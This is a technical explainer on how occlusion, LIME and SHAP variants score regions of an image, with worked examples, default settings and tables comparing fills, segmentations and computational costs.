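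An inpainter can put back the evidence it was supposed to remove. When the patch covered part of a freight car, the inpainter completed the car. The score then measures only the evidence in the patch that can't be inferred from the surrounding pixels. The inpainter also added feathers and beaks when it was used to fill in the background around a bird.

These experiments date from 2019, and image generators have improved since then. But *Back to the Baseline* notes that even with a diffusion model as the inpainter, it is difficult to separate the generator's effect from the classifier's. Filling 4,356 patch positions one by one would also be slow, taking almost 15 minutes at the 0.2 seconds per picture that Agarwal and Nguyen report.

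### Keeping the coarse content

Danese and colleagues use a fill that takes less computation in their own method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR). They divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid and replace each removed pixel with the mean colour of its square. This low-pass fill removes fine detail but keeps the broad pattern of light and colour.

One experiment compared a low-pass fill with constant grey and with a blur that changed each image by the same amount as the low-pass fill, measured by the mean squared difference. Each fill covered one 14 by 14 patch at a time in 244 photographs with outlined objects. Covering a background patch changed ResNet-50's class score more than covering the median object patch in 16.2% of cases with the low-pass fill, 18.5% with the matched blur and 22.4% with grey.

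A lower percentage is not always better, because classifiers also use backgrounds and some of the 16.2% may be real evidence. The difference between 22.4% and 16.2% is more informative, because both figures come from the same photographs and network, with only the fill changed. Switching from grey to the low-pass fill reduced the number of background patches that stood out by more than a quarter.

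Danese and colleagues also used the low-pass fill with occlusion, RISE, Kernel SHAP and a fourth method, on photographs of industrial defects and on tissue images. But the share of positive relevance within the target changed only slightly, by between −0.04 and +0.06.

### Five fills on radar images of floods

The choice of fill mattered much more in the flood study. Schlegel and Hänsch explained a network that labels each pixel of a radar image as water or background. They covered one patch at a time and scored it by the average drop in the probability of water over the area predicted as water outside the patch. Water usually looks dark on radar, so a dark fill isn't neutral.

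Schlegel and Hänsch compared five replacements for a removed patch: the darkest value in the data, the average background value, a constant drawn from the patch's surroundings, a patch from another image, and the original pixels in shuffled order. The darkest value made land look something like water, and the maps then gave land the highest scores. When they checked these maps by removing the top-ranked regions, water detection barely declined until they reached the water itself.

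For one group of images, mostly of wide rivers, replacing pixels with the average background value showed water supporting the prediction and land counting against it, while shuffling them showed the reverse. Shuffling a patch of open water leaves it looking like water, but shuffling a patch on the shore destroys the boundary, so the maps made by shuffling mainly highlighted shorelines.

No single fill was generally the most faithful to the network. The test of faithfulness also needed its own fill. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, which failed because the network labelled noisy areas as water regardless of what had been there.

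Agreement between fills can be misleading if they remove the same things. The local constant and the patches from other images gave maps similar to those from the average background value. Most of the data is background, so on average all three fills replaced a patch with background. A better check would compare fills that remove different things, such as an average value, which removes brightness and texture, and shuffling, which removes only the arrangement of the pixels.

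## How LIME scores regions of an image

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many random combinations of regions, each covering about half the image, whereas occlusion hides one patch at a time. LIME then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs and uses each region's coefficient as its score.

### The steps and their default settings

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how the standard LIME software works. The software first divides the picture into regions called superpixels, using the quickshift algorithm. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and moves it towards nearby points in denser areas. Pixels that end up at the same density peak form a superpixel. Users can't set the number of superpixels directly. Garreau and Mardaoui observed about 60 per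 photograph on average, and an example in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) has 84.

Next, the software draws 1,000 random vectors with one entry for each superpixel. Each entry is independently set, with equal probability, to one, which keeps the superpixel, or zero, which switches it off. For each vector, the software copies the picture, fills every switched-off superpixel with its own mean colour, and runs the classifier on the result. Explaining a second class requires no more forward passes, because each of the 1,000 passes returns the probabilities of all the classes.

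Copies that resemble the original count for more. The software compares each copy's vector with a vector of ones, which stands for the original, using the cosine distance: one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If a share t of the superpixels is off, this distance is 1 − √(1 − t), and the copy's weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

The width ν controls how quickly the weight falls, and its default is 0.25.

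The last calculation is a ridge regression, which finds the constant b and the coefficients β_k that minimise

Σ_j π_j (f_j − b − Σ_k β_k z_jk)² + λ Σ_k β_k²

Here f_j is the classifier's probability for copy j, and z_jk is 1 if superpixel k is on in that copy and 0 if off. The first term measures how badly the linear model fits the classifier's outputs, and the second penalises large coefficients. With 1,000 copies and the default λ of 1, the penalty shrinks the coefficients by less than 1%.

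The software then highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five. All the pixels in a superpixel share its score. Superpixels that count against the class are hidden unless the user asks for them. The picture looks the same whether the top coefficients are 0.3 or 0.003, so it helps to print the coefficients beside it.

The original paper used a somewhat different method. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the missing superpixels and used Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to select a few superpixels before fitting the final model. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took them about ten minutes.

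Other packages have their own defaults. Xplique uses 150 copies and a straight-line distance with a width of 45. The R version uses 1,000 copies, 50 superpixels and a grey fill. The description "LIME with default settings" is therefore incomplete without the name of the software.

### What "local" means

The "local" in LIME's name suggests that the linear model describes small changes to the picture. The default weights are as follows:

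| Superpixels switched off | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

A perturbed image that keeps half the superpixels has a distance of 1 − √0.5 = 0.293 from the original. With a kernel width of 0.25, its weight is exp(−0.293² / (2 × 0.25²)) = 0.50.

A copy with only a tenth of its superpixels switched off would get almost full weight, but the software almost never generates one. If each of 60 superpixels has a 50% chance of being switched off, about 95% of copies have between 23 and 37 off, and the chance of six or fewer is about 1 in 20 billion. The weights can therefore only favour some half-altered copies over others, and they raise the average share of visible superpixels only from 50% to about 51%. As a result, LIME's coefficients describe how the classifier behaves when about half the picture is missing.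 Ribeiro and colleagues also chose at random how many superpixels to keep, so lightly altered copies were common in their version.

The default fill removes mostly texture and fine detail from these copies, because a superpixel's mean colour is close to what was already there. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that LIME, like occlusion, can therefore miss the importance of regions that resemble their fill.

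Some evidence also doesn't belong to any one region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a prediction that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain. With the default fill, a superpixel in a sepia photograph would stay sepia when switched off.

The weights depend heavily on the choice of distance. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) describes LIME's standard kernel as using the straight-line distance between the vectors, which is the square root of the number of superpixels switched off. With a width of 0.25, its formula would give a copy with 30 superpixels off a weight below 10⁻²⁰⁰. *GLIME* (2023) attributes LIME's instability to very small weights, which let the penalty on large coefficients outweigh the data. This explanation doesn't fit the default cosine distance, which gives a typical weight of 0.5.

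The cosine distance counts superpixels without regard to their size, so switching off a large patch of sky changes the weight as much as switching off a small patch of fur. *Low-level building blocks*, in visualime's documentation, warns that the distance is a poor measure when regions differ greatly in size.

### Where the scores settle

Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME on the same picture give different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows. They derived a formula for those values, ignoring the small ridge penalty.

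Their proof guarantees stability only for impractically large samples. With 60 superpixels and the default width, their bound requires more than 10⁴⁹ copies for a 95% chance of a total error below 0.1. They acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many superpixels or the width is small. Running LIME again and comparing the results is the practical way to check whether 1,000 copies are enough.

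The formula becomes simple when the width is very large, so that every copy has a weight of 1. The coefficient of superpixel k is then

β_k = 2(E[f | k kept] − E[f])

E[f] is the average output over all copies, and E[f | k kept] is the average over those in which superpixel k is visible. Since each superpixel is visible in half the copies, E[f] lies midway between the averages with and without it. The coefficient is therefore the average output with the superpixel minus the average output without it. At the default kernel width and with 60 superpixels, the weights vary so little between copies that this difference is also a good approximation to what the standard software computes.

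RISE uses the first of these averages, E[f | k kept], as its score. In the earlier example of two redundant patches, RISE scored each useful patch 1 and an irrelevant patch 0.75. LIME's formula gives each useful patch 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5 and the irrelevant patch 0, which means that keeping the irrelevant patch doesn't change the average output.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) identifies the wide-kernel score as the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, and shows that with a very narrow kernel, LIME reduces to occlusion of one region at a time. The scores depend on the number of regions as well as the kernel width. If a picture had only two regions, the default weights would be 1 for the original, 0.50 for each copy with one region off, and 0.0003 for the copy with both off. If the classifier needed both regions, each would score almost exactly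 1, as under occlusion, whereas the wide-kernel formula would give each 0.5.

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the scores for a simple shape detector. It returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Switched-off superpixels turn black, so the detector returns 1 only if all p superpixels that contain part of the shape are visible. This happens in 1/2^p of the copies. Among the copies in which one of these superpixels is visible, the other p − 1 must be visible too, so the share is 1/2^(p−1). The score of each is

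2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1)

All other superpixels get zero.

| Superpixels containing the shape | Score of each | Total | Copies with the whole shape, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 250 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.19 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1 |

Their experiments on handwritten digits, with 1,000 copies and five repetitions, matched the theory closely. LIME passes this test because it marks the right regions and scores them equally. But it doesn't satisfy completeness, since removing the shape lowers the detector's output from 1 to 0 in every row, while the total score drops from 1 to 0.02 down the table. With ten superpixels, the result also depends on whether the sample includes at least one copy with the whole shape.

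Garreau and Mardaoui note that the scores halve even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel. Practical classifiers usually tolerate losing part of an object, so their scores should fall less steeply. LIME behaves more simply on a linear classifier, where its scores are closely related to integrated gradients, as a later section shows.

### The choice of regions

A different segmentation can thus change the scores even for the same picture and classifier. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, studied this on microscope images of blood cells. They trained a network to recognise malaria with 96% accuracy and marked the parasite by hand in 100 images of infected cells. For the 85 that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's top superpixel with the marked area using the Jaccard coefficient,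 which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb, which merges similar neighbouring pixels | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC, which clusters pixels around evenly spaced centres | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed, which grows compact regions from markers | 0.98 | 0.01 |

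Tuning quickshift closed most of the gap, so its default settings were a bigger problem than the algorithm. Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except default quickshift to maximise this same overlap, which makes the results look better than they would on new kinds of images. An overlap of 0.98 between a single superpixel and a hand-marked area is surprisingly high, and the calculation may have counted background pixels outside both regions. The hand-marked areas show where a person sees the parasite, which isn't necessarily what the network used. Still, the study shows that LIME's top region can depend heavily on a setting that few users change.

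According to *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), quickshift has particular trouble with overlapping objects, noise and patterns such as zebra stripes. Their tool lets the user outline an object by hand, then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately so that no region crosses the boundary. The user can also change an object's colour, shape or position and run the classifier again. When the researchers recoloured a skin lesion, the network's prediction changed from a mole (55% probability) to a benign keratosis (99.8%). Recolouring can reveal that a classifier relies on colour, which switching superpixels on and off may miss.

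More recent work outlines the regions with a segmentation model, a network trained to find the objects in a picture. DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME by Knab and colleagues, uses Segment Anything. It discards segments of fewer than 500 pixels, favors whole objects over their parts, and assigns any leftover area to the nearest segment. In a second round, it can split the highest-scoring objects into parts, such as the doors and windshield of a car, and score those.

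They tested it on 100 photographs with about 21 regions each, using 256 copies of each photograph. Removing the highlighted regions changed the predicted class in 72 photographs with Segment Anything, 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift. Segment Anything's higher count may partly come from removing more of the picture, since its explanations were less compact (0.17, compared with 0.15 for SLIC and 0.12 for quickshift). When Knab and colleagues removed regions one by one, standard LIME did worse with Segment Anything than with SLIC.

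In a study with 87 participants and 20 of the photographs, people preferred the object-shaped regions. Explanations based on Segment Anything got an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the next best method and 1.99 for quickshift. But the participants judged by intuition, and Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works. If a network recognised a dog by its collar, a region that covered the whole dog would look convincing but hide the collar's role. Knab and colleagues also expect their method to do less well where finding meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

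Scanned documents are one such case. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain the classifications of a ResNet-50 network that sorts scans into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with two kinds of region suited to a page, the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text and the cells of a regular grid. They ran LIME repeatedly on each page and measured how well the region rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings. They also measured the share of the variation in the network's output that LIME's linear model accounted for.

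| Regions | Agreement between runs | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 39% |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 22% |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 56% |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 51% |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 29% |

The most stable regions were the 16 cells of the coarse grid, which is drawn without regard to the page's content. Stability seems to depend largely on the number of regions, since fewer coefficients need fewer copies to estimate. A stable explanation can still be too coarse to be useful. Even with text boxes, the linear model did not account for nearly half the variation, so the scores are at best a partial description of what the network does. Telnoff and colleagues used a black fill, straight-line distance and no ridge penalty, so their figures may not hold exactly under the standard settings.

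The choice of regions also determined whether LIME exposed a flaw in the network. Many of these documents carry identification codes that differ by document type, and earlier studies had found that networks use them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with the surrounding background. The comparison favours text boxes because the 15 pages were chosen by their text-box results, but the earlier studies suggest that SLIC was missing a real shortcut. A user who saw only the SLIC maps would probably have concluded that the network was classifying pages by their content.

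### Why LIME doesn't score single pixels

Smaller regions would avoid such mergers, but if each region were a single pixel, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would have 50,176 coefficients, and 1,000 copies provide only 1,000 equations. Infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit all the outputs perfectly. For example, suppose two pixels are both visible in one copy, with an output of 0.6, and both hidden in another, with an output of 0. Scores of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 1 and −0.4 all fit equally well.

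LIME needs many randomly altered copies of an image even when it scores only a few dozen regions. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compared LIME's regression with RISE's simple averages on photographs divided into at most 49 regions. It scored each map by how much more the prediction fell when high-scoring pixels were removed first than when low-scoring pixels were removed first. With 50 copies, barely one per coefficient, LIME scored 6.8% and RISE 16.0%. With 400 copies, LIME was slightly ahead, at 24.1% to 22.9%. At that ratio of copies to regions, scoring 50,176 pixels individually would take several hundred thousand copies.

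Even that would probably not be enough, because a single pixel has little effect. Suppose the output varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a pixel's score is the difference between the average outputs with and without it. With 1,000 copies, the score has a random error of about 2 × 0.2/√1,000 = 0.013. If all the pixels together account for a probability of 1, the average pixel's share is 0.00002, and reducing the error to that size would take about 400 million copies. Regression can do better than simple averages because it allows for the effects of the other pixels, but only once it has more copies than coefficients.

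The default fill would also fail with one-pixel regions, because the mean colour of a single pixel is its own colour. Every copy would be identical to the original, and every score would be zero. Turning random pixels black instead would cover the picture in specks, and the scores would reflect how the network responds to that noise.

Fitting so many scores from so few copies therefore requires strong assumptions. Ridge regression finds the smallest coefficients that fit well, but the network's true dependence on its pixels may not be small and evenly spread. Lasso relies on the assumption that only a few pixels matter. Using superpixels means treating all the pixels in a patch as equally important, but it leaves few enough coefficients to estimate.

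Pihlgren and Främling make a milder assumption, that scores change gradually across the image. They give each region's mask soft edges, as RISE does, and set each pixel's score to the average of the regions' scores, weighted by how strongly each mask affects that pixel. They found that this smoothing and the choice of regions affected the quality of the maps more than whether the scores came from LIME, SHAP or RISE. The smoothed map has a value for every pixel, but all of them still come from at most 49 region scores.

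## How SHAP scores pixels and regions

SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", divides a fixed total among an image's pixels or regions, whereas LIME's region scores don't have to add up to any set total. SHAP's total is the difference between the classifier's output for the whole image and its output with everything hidden. SHAP divides it using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game.

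### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has n players and a payoff v(S) for every coalition S, meaning every group of players that could work together. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the payoff with the player minus the payoff without. This usually depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every order in which the players could arrive:

φ_i = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

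The sum runs over all coalitions S that don't include player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i when the order is random.

Lundberg and Lee give an example with two players, fever and cough. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of the symptoms, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the two orders give these marginal contributions:

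| Order of arrival | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 5 | −3 |
| Cough first | −3 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 |

The values add up to the score of 2. Occlusion would give each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for the score, and their answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to LIME's scores. This suggests that people find the division natural, but it is weak evidence that the division helps them understand an image classifier.

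For an image, the players are pixels or regions. The payoff v(S) is the class score or probability when only the pixels or regions in S are visible and a fill replaces the rest. Game theory sets the payoff of the empty coalition to zero, but a classifier usually gives a nonzero output even when the whole image is hidden. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* that subtracting the empty coalition's payoff from every coalition's payoff fixes this. The Shapley values stay the same because the subtracted amount cancels out of every marginal contribution.

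### The conditions that single it out

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies the game-theory versions of all four conditions: completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition (an input with no effect gets zero).

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. It starts with a game that has value 1 if p particular players are all present and 0 otherwise. The other players never add anything, so they get zero. The p players are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so each gets 1/p. Every other game is a weighted sum of these all-or-nothing games, so linearity determines its scores as well. The sickness score, for example, is 5 if fever is present, plus 5 if cough is present, minus 8 if both are, so fever gets 5 − 8/2 = 1, as before.

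The shape detector in the previous section outputs 1 when the whole shape is present and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers ten superpixels, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, compared with a LIME score of 0.002.

Lundberg and Lee replace symmetry and linearity with one condition they call consistency. It requires that if the model changes so that a region adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the region's score doesn't fall. They conclude that any additive method whose scores aren't Shapley values violates completeness or consistency. This is a good argument for Shapley's rule once the players and the payoff are fixed, but it doesn't help choose them.

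### Why exact values are out of reach

An exact calculation requires the payoff of all 2^n coalitions. With 20 regions, that is about a million forward passes. With 50 superpixels, it is about 1.1 × 10^15, which would take roughly 36,000 years at 1,000 images per second. If each pixel of a 224 by 224 image is a player, there are 2^50,176 coalitions, a number with 15,105 digits.

The most direct approximation is to sample random orders of the regions. For each order, the software starts with everything hidden and reveals one region at a time, recording how much each one changes the output. With 50 regions, one order takes 51 forward passes and gives one marginal contribution per region. Averaging 100 orders takes about 5,000 passes and cuts the random error to a tenth of that from a single order. Scoring single pixels instead of regions takes 50,177 passes per order.

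### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores at once with a regression like LIME's. It runs the classifier on copies of the image with different regions hidden, and finds the constant φ_0 and the scores φ_k that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × (v(z) − φ_0 − Σ_k φ_k z_k)²

Here z_k is 1 if region k is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A copy with s of the n regions visible has the weight

π = (n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

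where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of n. The weight is infinite when everything is hidden or everything is visible, so the fit must match those two outputs exactly. The first makes φ_0 the output for the hidden image, and the second makes the scores complete. Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP in this form has no penalty on large coefficients. Lundberg and Lee proved that the solution over all coalitions is exactly the Shapley values.

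With ten regions, the weights compare with LIME's default weights as follows:

| Visible regions | Number of coalitions | Kernel SHAP weight of each | Kernel SHAP weight of all together | LIME weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.0125 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.0125 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original image. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric and highest for copies with nearly all regions hidden or nearly all visible, because these show what a region can do alone and what is lost without it. With 50 regions, copies with exactly one region visible or exactly one hidden carry about 23% of Kernel SHAP's total weight. LIME's random sampling would produce such a copy about once in 11 trillion draws.

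In the sickness score example, the weights affect even the sign of each symptom's attribution. Kernel SHAP must exactly match the scores of 0 with neither symptom and 2 with both, so it gives each symptom 1. LIME's default formula gives the case with neither symptom a weight of only 0.0003. Ignoring the small ridge penalty, its line fits the other three cases almost perfectly, with a constant of 8 and −3 for each symptom. The line therefore predicts a score of about 8 with neither symptom, where the true score is 0.

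In practice, Kernel SHAP also uses a sample of coalitions, so its scores vary from run to run. In tests on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model runs than sampling orders to reach similar accuracy. But like LIME, it is hard to use on single pixels, because the regression then has one coefficient per pixel and needs more copies of the image than coefficients. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 copies to explain the classification of a handwritten digit, an image with far fewer pixels than a photograph.

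Pelegrina and colleagues extend the regression by adding terms for pairs or triples of players. A pair's term is negative if the two are redundant and positive if they work better together. They proved that, with suitable weights, solving the regression over all coalitions still gives the exact Shapley values. The added terms mean more coefficients to estimate. An image with 50 regions needs 1,275 with pairs and 20,875 with triples as well, so for images the method suits a few dozen regions at most.

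### Owen values and Partition SHAP

The SHAP software's default method for images is Partition SHAP, which avoids evaluating most coalitions by grouping the players. It computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. A player can still join any subset of its own group, but every other group is either included whole or left out.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give an example with six players in three teams: {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The Owen value of player 1 is a weighted sum of eight marginal contributions:

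| Other teams already present | Weight if player 2 is absent | Weight if player 2 is present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| {6} | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| {3, 4, 5} and {6} | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The weights come from letting the teams arrive in random order, and the players within each team arrive in random order too. Player 1's team arrives first with probability 1/3, and player 1 arrives before player 2 half the time, so the weight for player 1 arriving before everyone else is 1/6. An ordinary Shapley value would need 32 marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the other five players.

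The choice of teams affects the scores. Suppose players 1 and 2 are on one team, player 6 is on another, and the payoff is 1 only if all three are present. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each. Owen values first divide the payoff equally between these two teams, so player 6 gets 1/2 and players 1 and 2 get 1/4 each. On an image, a region can therefore score higher just because the hierarchy puts it in a separate branch. According to SHAP's documentation, Shapley and Owen values are the same for linear models.

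Partition SHAP builds its teams by cutting the image in half along its longer side, then halving each half, and so on, regardless of content. If region T splits into T_1, which contains pixel i, and T_2, the Owen value is

Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ Ω_i(Q, T_1) + ½ Ω_i(Q ∪ T_2, T_1)

Q is the part of the image outside T that is already visible. The two terms cover the cases where the other half is hidden and where it is visible. When the software stops splitting, every pixel in the region gets an equal share of the region's marginal contribution:

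Ω_i(Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|

The calculation starts with the whole image as T and nothing visible as Q. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.7 with only the left half visible, 0.2 with only the right half and 0.9 with both. The left half adds 0.6 on its own and 0.7 when the right half is visible, so its value is the average, 0.65. The right half's value is 0.15, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.8.

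The first split needs two new forward passes, one for each half. At the next level, each half has to be split twice, once with the other half hidden and once with it visible. The number of passes a(d) for a tree of depth d is therefore

a(d) = 4 a(d − 1) + 2, with a(0) = 0

which gives a(d) = ⅔ (4^d − 1). (The closed formula printed in the appendix to *ShapBPT* has d − 1 in place of d, which would make the first split free.)

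| Depth | Regions | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 170 |
| 6 | 64 | 2,730 |
| 8 | 256 | 43,690 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2.9 billion |

These figures exclude the two passes for the complete image and the hidden one. The number of passes grows with the square of the number of regions, as SHAP's *Exact explainer* also states. This is far slower than exponential growth, but scoring every pixel of a 256 by 256 image would still take 2.9 billion passes.

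The software therefore limits the number of passes, to 500 in an example from SHAP's documentation. Rashid and colleagues describe the software as repeatedly splitting the region with the highest total value, using two passes per split. A limit of 500 passes allows at most 249 splits, and so at most 250 final regions. In a 224 by 224 image, those regions average at least 200 pixels each. Danese and colleagues point out Partition SHAP's advantage on large images. For patches of a fixed size, the number of passes grows with the square of the image's side length in Kernel SHAP, but only with the logarithm of the side length in Partition SHAP, as long as the number of regions that need splitting at each level stays the same.

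The search can miss evidence. If one half of a region raises the class score by 0.3 and the other half lowers it by 0.3, the region's total is zero, and the software may never split it.

### Gradient SHAP and DeepSHAP

Gradient SHAP and DeepSHAP use the network's internals instead of hiding regions, so they can score single colour values but are not model-agnostic.

Gradient SHAP averages integrated gradients over many reference images:

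R_i^c = E[(x_i − x_i') × ∂S_c/∂x_i], with the gradient at x' + α(x − x')

Each sample uses a reference image x' drawn at random from a background set and a random α between 0 and 1. The version in Captum, a library of attribution methods, also adds a little noise to the image for each sample. It computes the gradient at a random point between the noisy image and the reference, multiplies it by the difference between the two images, and averages the results over the samples.

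Despite the name, these averages approach the average of the integrated gradients, which generally differs from the Shapley values that Kernel SHAP estimates. SHAP's documentation links integrated gradients to an extension of Shapley values to games with infinitely many players. In effect, each pixel's change in brightness is split into tiny steps, and all the pixels change together at an even rate. For the function min(x_1, x_2) in the earlier example, integrated gradients give all the credit to x_1, while the ordinary Shapley values are equal. Taking more samples removes random error but not this difference.

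DeepSHAP is based on DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee observed that exact Shapley values are easy to calculate for simple parts of a network, such as a weighted sum, a ReLU or a step that keeps the largest of several values. DeepSHAP divides each part's Shapley values by the changes in its inputs to get multipliers, then multiplies these backwards through the network as DeepLIFT does.

Lundberg and Lee illustrate the largest-value step with three men who answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group earns $1 for each correct answer by its best man, so it earns $5. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4 alone, so they split it equally, and the last dollar goes to the first man. The Shapley values are therefore $3, $2 and $0.

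Even when DeepSHAP's values are exact for each part of a network, they may not be exact for the whole network. Suppose the next step subtracts 4 and applies a ReLU, so that 5 becomes 1. DeepSHAP's multiplier for this step is 1/5, and the three inputs get 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The second input alone can't raise the maximum above 4, and it adds nothing when the first is present, so its true Shapley value is 0 and the first input's is 1. DeepSHAP's values add up to the correct total, but it gives 40% of the credit to an input that doesn't affect the output in any coalition.

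Averaged over a set of background images, DeepSHAP's scores add up to the output for the image minus the average output for the background, according to the documentation of SHAP. The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it scores | Access needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Usually superpixels or patches | Output only | One forward pass per copy, with more copies than regions |
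| Partition SHAP | Regions of varying size | Output only | Two forward passes per split |
| Gradient SHAP | Single colour values | Gradient at the input | One forward and one backward pass per sample |
| DeepSHAP | Single colour values | Values inside every layer | About one forward and one backward pass per reference image |

### Fitting the hierarchy to the picture

Partition SHAP can cut through a dog's face, and it then takes many more splits to separate the dog from the background. Two methods from 2026 still use Owen values but build a hierarchy that follows the content of the image.

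ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, uses a binary partition tree. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two adjoining regions with the smallest distance:

distance = colour² × area × √perimeter

All three terms describe the region that the merger would create. The colour term sums the squared ranges of the red, green and blue channels. The area term discourages large regions, which keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter term favours compact shapes.

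For example, suppose two pieces of sky would form a 30 by 30 square in which each channel varies by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The colour term is 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075, and the distance is 0.0075 × 900 × √120, or about 74. A piece of sky and a piece of fur would form a 10 by 10 square in which each channel varies by 0.5. Their distance is 0.75 × 100 × √40, or about 474. The two pieces of sky merge first, although they form a much larger square.

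An image with n pixels needs n − 1 mergers to become a single region, and building this tree takes no forward passes. ShapBPT then works down the tree from the top with the same recursion and budget as Partition SHAP. When Rashid and colleagues left out the colour term, the overlap between the maps and the outlined objects fell by about 13%, while leaving out the perimeter term reduced it by less than 3%.

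ShapBPT can divide a region that turns out to be important, as long as passes remain. LIME also uses regions of similar colour but can't divide them. Segment Anything, which DSEG-LIME uses to find regions, can't simply replace ShapBPT's tree. Rashid and colleagues explain that its regions can overlap and don't nest, whereas Owen values need groups that don't overlap.

Colour is still only a rough guide to which pixels affect the network's output. A white dog on snow might not be separated from its background until far down the tree, and the evaluation budget may run out before then.

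*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the classifier to build the hierarchy. O-Shap first divides the image along edges found by the Canny algorithm, which looks for sharp changes in brightness. It then runs the classifier on each segment alone, with the rest of the image replaced by a mean value, and merges adjoining segments with similar scores. It repeats the scoring and merging until one segment covers the image, usually after four or five levels. The same photograph can therefore have different hierarchies for different classes.

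Zhou and colleagues want a hierarchy in which any segment that contains a recognisable part of the class is itself recognisable. If the classifier detects a dog in a segment that shows only the face, it should also detect one in the larger segment around it. Their proof that O-Shap guarantees this assumes that a merged segment's score is about the average of its parts' scores, but neural networks don't have to behave that way. An ear and a muzzle might each score close to zero alone and high together. An ear that scores close to zero alone could also merge with a patch of grass that also scores close to zero.

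The dummy condition applies only to a player that has no effect in any coalition. This weakens the case Zhou and colleagues make for Owen values, because they argue that the condition is unsuitable for images on the grounds that a pixel may have no effect as long as its neighbours are visible. If either of two patches is enough for the classifier to recognise a dog, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, even though removing just one of them changes nothing. The better reason to use Owen values is that they require fewer evaluations. Zhou and colleagues estimate that arranging 50 features in nested levels of 2, 5 and 5 reduces the number from 2^50 to 4,096.

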